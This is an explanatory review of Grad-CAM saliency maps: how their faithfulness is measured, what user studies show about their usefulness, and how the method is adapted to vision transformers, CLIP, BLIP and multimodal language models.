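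The study also found that every class-specific method highlighted the lesion on one malignant scan, but their deletion scores differed considerably, so looking at a map reveals little about how well it scores. The results come from a single network that classified only 57% of the scans correctly. A map can be faithful to a weak network, but the same methods might not do best on a stronger one.

### Testing the tests

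To find out which of these measures can be trusted, Domeniconi and colleagues first scored deliberately useless maps. One had a value of 0.5 at every pixel except for a single 0 and a single 1. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, its average drop was comparable to those of real methods. Multiplying an image by 0.5 only darkens it, and the networks could apparently still recognize the object.

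The same map also got a misleadingly good score on ADCC, a combined metric that includes the average drop and was meant to catch such cases, but not on ROAD. ROAD removes pixels in two orders, from most to least important and the reverse, and fills each gap by blending in the surrounding pixels. Its score is the difference in confidence between the two orders, which should be large for a useful map.

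They then tested the measures on images where the correct answer was known. They placed circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and trained networks to name the shape, which the networks did correctly about 99% of the time. All classes had the same kinds of background, so the background gave no help and the correct map should cover the shape. They produced maps with ten methods and checked which measures gave the highest scores to the maps that best matched the shapes.

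The average drop correlated least with the correct answers, both on the shapes and on a second artificial dataset, of birds. ARCC, a new score proposed by Domeniconi and colleagues, correlated most on the shapes. It combines ROAD with a preference for maps that are dark overall and a check that the map stays similar after the program masks the image with it. On the birds, ROAD alone did about as well as ARCC.

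ROAD, like deletion, depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in one map to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and fills the picture with bright areas. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

The evidence against the average drop is convincing because the flat map and the known answers both support it. The case for ARCC is weaker because its preference for dark maps suits a dataset with many very small shapes but might be less suitable for a network that uses the whole scene. The shape's outline also only approximates the correct answer, since a network could recognize a triangle from one corner. The ten methods included Grad-CAM++ and Guided Grad-CAM but not plain Grad-CAM.

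### Sharper maps can be less faithful

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on a small convolutional network that recognizes 38 hand signs. They used 200 test images and filled removed regions with a blurred version of the photograph.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop | Images with higher confidence |
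|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% | 7.50% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% | 0.50% |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | not tested | not tested |

The Grad-CAM++ maps were tight around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Grad-CAM did better on all four measures, although most viewers would probably prefer the tighter maps. Ahmed and Syfullah attribute Grad-CAM's better results to the network's use of context beyond the fingers, which the Grad-CAM++ maps leave out.

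The average drop exaggerates the difference because it gives better scores to maps that cover more of the image. Grad-CAM also does better on deletion and insertion, which are less biased in this way, but by a smaller margin.

Ahmed and Syfullah also use the maps as evidence that the network bases its answers on the hand and not on the background. In each of eight examples, the brightest point was on the hand, even in front of coloured lockers or a whiteboard covered in writing. The deletion test supports this reading. But the maps don't show what the network has learned about hands. It classified 96.37% of the test images correctly when the same people appeared in training and testing, but only 85.18% when Ahmed and Syfullah kept six of the 36 signers out of the training data and tested on them. Some of what the network had learned was evidently specific to the people it had seen.

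### Maps from better and worse networks

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) examined whether more accurate networks also have more faithful maps. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network with some features of transformers, and trained each network on ten sets of 80 ImageNet classes. Their analysis covers three of these sets, with ten versions of each network per set, saved at different stages of training. The resulting 90 versions range in accuracy from about 10% to 80%.

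One paper measured Grad-CAM's faithfulness as the correlation between a region's value in the map and the change in the output after removing that region. In all three architectures, this correlation showed no consistent trend as accuracy rose. The abstract's claim that faithfulness improved during training for the two more complex networks is based on CRAFT, a different method that looks for recurring visual concepts.

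As VGG-16 and ResNet-50 improved during training, their maps became more concentrated and more sensitive to small changes in the image. In VGG-16, the maps looked more focused without a measurable gain in faithfulness. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the most stable maps and VGG-16 the least stable. Sensitivity is not necessarily a fault of the map, because the network's own computation may change just as much.

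### What people can tell from a map

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, so neither tested the Grad-CAM heatmap on its own.

In the first study, 43 workers saw visualizations of photographs that each contained exactly two kinds of object, and said which of the two each visualization showed. The study covered 90 combinations of image and class, with nine answers for each. Workers named the right class in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

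The gain of almost 17 points suggests that the coarse map adds information about the class. But guessing gives 50% on average, so even with Guided Grad-CAM people were only 11 points better than chance. With guided backpropagation, they scored below chance. Its pictures look nearly the same for both classes, so they gave workers little information for choosing between them, and several workers may have made the same wrong guess about the same picture.

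The second study tested whether people could recognize the better of two networks. VGG-16 is more accurate than AlexNet on PASCAL VOC, with an average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. For images that both had classified correctly, 54 workers compared a picture from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2 where positive scores favoured VGG-16. The average was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation.

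Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the pictures can help people trust the network that generalizes better. However, the workers showed most of this preference even without Grad-CAM. They may also have been responding to how clean the pictures looked. If VGG-16 produces cleaner pictures, they would choose it whether or not it was the better classifier. A test with several pairs of networks, including some in which the weaker network had the cleaner pictures, could have separated the two explanations.

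Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) later gave people a harder and more practical task in *HIVE*, which tested whether maps help them notice a network's mistakes. They recruited 50 workers for each of 19 studies, covering Grad-CAM and three other methods. They hid the class names so that workers had to rely on the maps rather than their own knowledge.

In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw maps for four possible classes and picked both the correct class and the one they thought the network had chosen. Random guessing in this second task would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results for plain Grad-CAM.

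| | Bird species | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that workers believed | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Wrong predictions that workers believed | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Found the correct class when the network was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Found the correct class when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Found the network's choice when it was right | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Found the network's choice when it was wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

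Workers believed two thirds of the wrong bird predictions and only a slightly larger share of the right ones. If half of the predictions had been wrong, the workers would have judged 52.6% of them correctly.

The last row is more favourable to Grad-CAM. Even when the network misidentified the bird, workers could pick out the species it had predicted about half the time, twice as often as by guessing. The maps therefore contained information about the network's prediction, but they were of almost no use for finding the correct species in those cases.

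Kim and colleagues describe the workers' belief in wrong predictions as confirmation bias. The study can't show that the maps caused this belief, since no group judged the predictions without maps. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, because the class names were hidden. The workers also weren't bird experts. An expert might have noticed that a map marked an irrelevant part of the wing.

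Kim and colleagues also checked whether the workers were more confident when the Grad-CAM maps located the object better. They scored the maps with the pointing game, a version of it that considers the whole map, and the overlap with the object. The correlation between these scores and confidence was close to zero, so a method that improves the scores may not help the people who use it.

Even so, people wanted explanations. Across the four methods, workers said that a network without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they chose it over one with explanations for a low-risk use, such as identifying birds. For a high-risk use, such as driving, it would have to be 10.9 points more accurate.

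### The doctor and nurse experiment

The best-known practical use of Grad-CAM is in the original preprint, where Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on the test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hair, and the network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and several male nurses for doctors.

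The researchers then counted the people in the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. It reached 90% accuracy on what they call a more balanced test set.

The rise in accuracy from 82% to 90% is good evidence that the training images were biased and that balancing them helped. It is weaker evidence about the maps, because balancing the images would have raised accuracy just as much if the maps had marked the stethoscopes or if nobody had looked at a map. It is also unclear whether both figures refer to the same test images.

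The map only raised the suspicion of bias. A network might use a face to find the person, judge age or recognize a surgical mask, so a bright face on the map doesn't show that the network is using gender. The evidence for that came from the count of men and women and the pattern of the mistakes. Someone could have found the same bias without computing gradients if they had thought to sort the network's errors by gender.

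## Networks and outputs to which Grad-CAM applies

Selvaraju and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to captioning and question-answering networks as well as classifiers, "without architectural changes or re-training". That is true of the networks they used, but the method still has requirements:

- The user must be able to read the activations of an inner layer and run a backward pass to it.
- The units in that layer must keep their place in the image.
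- The output to be explained must be a number that changes smoothly with the activations.

### Where the requirements fail

Grad-CAM needs a network's activations and gradients, so people outside a company cannot compute a map for a model that the company offers only through a web service returning answers alone. They can still cover parts of the image and watch how the output changes, as Zeiler and Fergus did with a grey square. RISE does this with many random masks, and gives a region a high value if the output tends to be high when the region is visible. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes RISE as treating the network as a black box. The method requires a full run of the network for every mask. If the service returns only a word and no probability, users can only count how often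 the word changes.

The second requirement rules out networks made only of fully connected layers, since each unit mixes values from the whole image. It also rules out any part of a larger system that has no layer with an image grid, such as a program that classifies a photograph using only another program's written description of it.

Grad-CAM explains the score for a class rather than the predicted class name, because the name is not a number and usually stays the same when one activation changes slightly. Some classifiers have no suitable score. For example, a decision tree that sorts images by their pooled feature maps has an output that jumps at a few thresholds and is constant between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the map is blank.

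### A seed for any number

The one-hot seed is a special case of a more general rule. Let $z$ be the network's outputs and $S$ the number to be explained, computed from them. The seed has the entries $s_m = \partial S/\partial z_m$, and the backward pass gives

$$\sum_m s_m\,\frac{\partial z_m}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

If $S$ is a single class score, the seed has one 1 and is otherwise zero. The table shows the seed for other targets.

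| Output | Number to explain | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| Class | The class score | 1 for the class |
| Segmented region | The sum of a class's scores over the region's pixels | 1 for that class at each of those pixels |
| Detected box | The class score of that box | 1 for that class in that box |
| Answer to a question | The score of the answer | 1 for the answer |
| Caption | The log probability of its words | At each word, 1 minus its probability, and minus the probability of every other word |
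| Match between image and text | The dot product of their vectors | The text's vector |

Eshghi and colleagues also list a detector's box and a feature vector among the possible targets. To use a feature vector, the user first has to reduce it to a single number, for instance by comparing it with another image's vector.

Segmentation and detection expose the weakness of averaging the gradients. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and a feature map that responds to dogs has the values

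$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

A detector has drawn a box around the dog at the top left, and the box's score depends only on the top-left activation, with a gradient of 2. The channel weight is 2/4 = 0.5, and the Grad-CAM map is

$$0.5A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM highlights both dogs equally, although only one of them affected the score. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same location, so its map is 8 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's error matters less for a class score, because the user is asking about dogs in general. For a box or a segmented region, the user wants to know about one particular dog, but Grad-CAM mainly shows which features affected the output.

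### Captions

Selvaraju and colleagues used neuraltalk2, in which a VGG-16 processes the image and a recurrent language model writes the caption one word at a time. For a caption with the words $w_1$ to $w_n$, they computed the gradient of its log probability at the last convolutional layer:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\ \text{image})$$

A caption's log probability is the sum of its words' log probabilities, so its map before the ReLU is the sum of one map per word. Unlike a raw class score, each word's log probability also depends on the scores of competing words. If the network gives the caption's word a probability of 0.6 and two other words 0.3 and 0.1, backpropagation at that step starts with gradients of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 for the three words' scores.

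When the chosen word has a probability of 0.99, its entry is only 0.01. Words the network was almost sure of therefore tend to add little to the map, even if they name something in the picture. For example, after "a slice of", the language model may give "pizza" a high probability with little information from the image.

In one published example, the map marks every kite and person mentioned in the caption, though they are small. In another, it marks a man and a pizza but not the woman nearby, whom the caption doesn't mention. Selvaraju and colleagues also computed neuraltalk2's maps for captions that a different network, DenseCap, had written for separate boxes in an image. The maps highlighted roughly the same boxes, although neuraltalk2 had learned only from captions of whole images. These pictures were selected, so they show that caption maps can depend on the wording, but not how often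 they do so correctly.

### Questions about pictures

The question-answering network combines a convolutional network for the picture with a recurrent network for the question, and scores 1,000 possible answers. This is classification again, so the seed is one-hot. For the question "What color is the firehydrant?", Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for three answers from the same picture. The map for "red" marked the red lower part of the hydrant, the one for "yellow" marked the yellow cap, and the one for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

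The picture and the question were the same each time, so the maps depend on the answer. They don't show why the network preferred one answer to the others, because each map is computed from one answer's raw score.

To compare such maps with human attention, Selvaraju and colleagues used data that Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) had collected for *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. Online workers saw a blurred picture, a question and its answer, and sharpened the parts that someone would need to see to answer the question. The comparison shrinks both maps to 14×14 values and computes the rank correlation between them. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.136 over 1,374 image-question pairs, but comparing it with the figures that Das and colleagues report for the same pairs changes how it can be interpreted.

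| Compared with the workers' maps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another worker's map | 0.623 |
| A program that predicts eye movements and ignores the question | 0.497 |
| The same bright spot in the centre of every picture | 0.458 |
| Attention maps from two question-answering networks | 0.246 to 0.264 |
| Grad-CAM, on a network without attention | 0.136 |
| Random maps | 0 |

The figure supports only the claim that the maps agree with people more than random maps do, which is weaker than Selvaraju and colleagues' conclusion that the network is surprisingly good at finding the regions it needs. A spot placed in the centre, regardless of the picture or the question, agrees with people far better than the maps do.

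When Das and colleagues removed the pairs in which people had favoured the centre, the best attention map's score fell from 0.264 to 0.114, and the score of the program for eye movements fell to −0.063. Grad-CAM's 0.136 covers all the pairs, so some of it may also come from objects in the middle. But Grad-CAM's final ReLU probably lowers its score, because it sets many positions to zero and they can't be ranked against each other.

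### Patches instead of feature maps

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps. The standard ViT-B/16 cuts an image of 224×224 pixels into 14×14 = 196 patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers. It adds one more token, the class token, from which the last layer computes the class scores. Each of its 12 blocks contains an attention step, in which every token takes in a weighted mix of information from all the tokens. To apply Grad-CAM, a program has to do the following:

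1. It reads the 197 tokens at a chosen point in the network.
2. It runs a backward pass from the class score to these tokens.
3. It drops the class token, which has no place in the image.
4. It arranges the 196 patch tokens in 14 rows of 14. Each of the 768 entries in a token now forms one feature map.
5. It computes the channel weights and the weighted sum as before.

If $T_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of patch token $i$, the formulas are

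$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial T_{ik}}, \qquad L_i^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c\, T_{ik}\Big)$$

So the network needs no change, but the method does, as *an interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026) also notes.

Grad-CAM produces a map of zeros when applied to the output of a vision transformer's last layer. The class scores depend only on the class token, which receives no information from the patch tokens after the last attention step, so the gradients of all patch tokens there are exactly zero. The program has to read the tokens before that step. The popular software library pytorch-grad-cam reads them at the start of a block. Alternatively, the program can take the channel weights from the class token's gradient and apply them to the patch tokens.

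Some transformers don't have this difficulty because they average their patch tokens and pass the result to one linear layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that plain CAM works on these models without changes or retraining. Grad-CAM, computed on the tokens before they are averaged, gives CAM's map divided by the number of tokens, except that Grad-CAM also applies a ReLU. The proof is the same as for convolutional networks.

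Token entries can also be negative, as can feature maps taken before the ReLU, so a patch can be bright because it lacks a feature that lowers the class score.

### What attention does to position

A token in a vision transformer can depend on the entire image from the first block onwards, whereas an activation in a convolutional network can depend only on the part of the image within its receptive field.

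Take a patch of grass and a patch of dog, and a single feature, "dog", with values of 0 and 5. In the attention step, the grass token gives a weight of 0.8 to the dog and 0.2 to itself, while the dog token gives 0.5 to each. The step adds the resulting mix to each token's old value:

- The grass token becomes 0 + 0.2·0 + 0.8·5 = 4.
- The dog token becomes 5 + 0.5·0 + 0.5·5 = 7.5.

If this feature supports the class, the grass is now about half as bright as the dog in the map. The network may have used the grass token, but the information in that token came from the dog. Adding the token's old value preserves some of its link to its patch, but the next attention step weakens that link again. A bright area in a map from a late block is therefore weaker evidence about the pixels beneath it than a bright area in a VGG-16 map.

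An earlier block has mixed its tokens less, but more of the network's computation comes after it, and Grad-CAM replaces all of that computation with one slope per channel. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed maps for one picture of a terrier at blocks throughout a ViT-B/16. Some maps marked the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Middle blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last block. Looking plausible doesn't make those maps more faithful to the network, so a researcher who picks the block with the best-looking map has partly chosen the result.

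With 12 blocks, six places to read values in each block and two ways to compute the weights, Grad-CAM can produce 144 maps for one network and one class. Wall and colleagues also reviewed 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited a source for it, while 101 cited only methods made for convolutional networks. The sample comes from a few computer vision and machine learning venues, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Still, readers evidently can't tell from the phrase "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" which map was computed.

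### Grad-CAM against attention-based methods

A transformer's attention weights can also be used to make a heatmap. Raw attention shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch in the last attention step. Attention rollout combines the weights from all blocks. Each attention step has parallel sets of weights, called heads. Rollout averages each block's weights over its heads, adds the identity matrix to account for the old values that each token keeps, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. Neither method uses the class score, so both give the same map for "cat" and "dog".

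Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, compared these methods with Grad-CAM and with their own, which traces relevance back through the network and multiplies it by the gradients of the attention weights. The first two rows of the table show how well the maps match objects' outlines in 4,276 ImageNet pictures. For the other two rows, Chefer and colleagues removed pixels step by step and recorded the network's accuracy.

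| Measure (%) | Raw attention | Rollout | Grad-CAM | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels classified correctly | 67.84 | 73.54 | 64.44 | 79.70 |
| Overlap with the object | 46.37 | 55.42 | 40.82 | 61.95 |
| Accuracy, brightest pixels removed first (lower is better) | 23.99 | 20.05 | 34.06 | 17.03 |
| Accuracy, darkest pixels removed first (higher is better) | 45.55 | 53.10 | 41.52 | 54.16 |

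Grad-CAM comes last in every row, behind even raw attention. In this version, the feature maps were the class token's attention weights in the last attention step, one map per head. Grad-CAM started from the same numbers as raw attention, and weighting them by averaged gradients made the maps worse. The choice of layer can't be the whole reason, because Chefer and colleagues' own method still reached an overlap of 59.93% when they restricted it to that layer. Their method computes a relevance value for each attention weight and multiplies it by that weight's own gradient. The relevance values, the lack of averaging over positions, or both may explain the better result.

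These results cover only one of many adaptations of Grad-CAM, tested by researchers proposing a rival method. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM did as well as the best transformer method. The outline test also favors rollout, whose maps ignore the class, because most ImageNet pictures contain a single object. In pictures with two kinds of object, only Grad-CAM and the method of Chefer and colleagues gave different maps for the two classes, though Chefer and colleagues found Grad-CAM's maps unconvincing.

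More recent methods try to follow the transformer's structure more closely. GradSkip, by Buratti and colleagues, gives more weight to heads that matter for the score and concentrate on few patches. It also estimates, for each image, how much of a block's output came from attention and how much was carried over from the block's input. They report the best faithfulness on ImageNet and on a set of blood cell images, with less than a fourteenth of the computation of the best existing methods. However, GradSkip starts from the absolute values of gradients and activations, so a patch that counts strongly against a class can start with as much relevance as one that supports it.

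### Matching images with text

CLIP turns an image into a vector $F_I$ and a text into a vector $F_T$, and the score for the pair is their similarity. If both vectors have length 1, this is the dot product, and

$$S = F_I \cdot F_T, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial F_I} = F_T$$

The text's vector is the seed for the backward pass, like a class's row of weights in an ordinary classifier, except that the user can create a new vector by writing new text. Scaling the image vector to length 1 adds a step to the backward pass but doesn't change the principle.

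Some versions of CLIP have a convolutional image encoder, to which Grad-CAM applies directly. *Exploiting CLIP-based Multi-modal Approach for Artwork Classification and Retrieval* (2023) applied it to the encoder's last convolutional layer to show which parts of an artwork matched a description. The paper takes four plausible maps as a sign that CLIP would work well on art, but four maps are weak evidence for this. For the transformer versions, *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) derives a map from the structure of the layers, and applies the same derivation to the text encoder to show which words mattered.

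Grad-CAM maps computed from raw similarity scores tend to overlap for different texts, as maps from other raw scores do. One remedy, used in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, is to apply a softmax over the scores for several texts.

BLIP and similar models can go further and mix the two inputs through cross-attention, in which each word's token gathers information from the image tokens. The result is one token per word, with no image grid. Wall and colleagues point out that only two things in such a block still have a place in the image, namely the image tokens that enter it and the attention weights between words and patches. With the attention weights $B^h_{ji}$ of head $h$ between word $j$ and patch $i$, the map for one word is

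$$L_{ji} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{hj}\, B^h_{ji}\Big), \qquad \alpha_{hj} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S}{\partial B^h_{ji}}$$

where $N$ is the number of patches. The heads take the place of channels. $S$ is still the score for the whole sentence, so the map for "dog" shows where the word "dog" drew support for the match, which is not the same as evidence that the picture contains a dog.

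Wall and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to BLIP and found that the maps varied by word and block. In late blocks, the maps for ordinary words became diffuse or vanished. As in a plain vision transformer, this happens because BLIP's matching score is computed from a single class token.

### Models that write their answers

A multimodal language model takes an image and a text and writes its answer token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. Someone with access to the model's weights can treat the answer like a caption and start the backward pass from the log probability of one token or of the whole answer. In the answer "The hydrant is red", the useful token is "red", but its map depends on the words before it. If the model has already written "This red hydrant is", the next "red" is nearly certain, so its gradient almost vanishes and the map shows little about how the model recognised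 the colour.

When a model writes a longer answer, the gradient also misses part of the image's influence. Suppose the model first writes that the cap is yellow and the base is red, and then answers "two colours". The image influenced the answer partly by determining the earlier words. Choosing a word is a discrete step that no gradient passes through, so a backward pass from "two" treats those words as given. Including this part of the influence would require altering the image and letting the model write the whole answer again.
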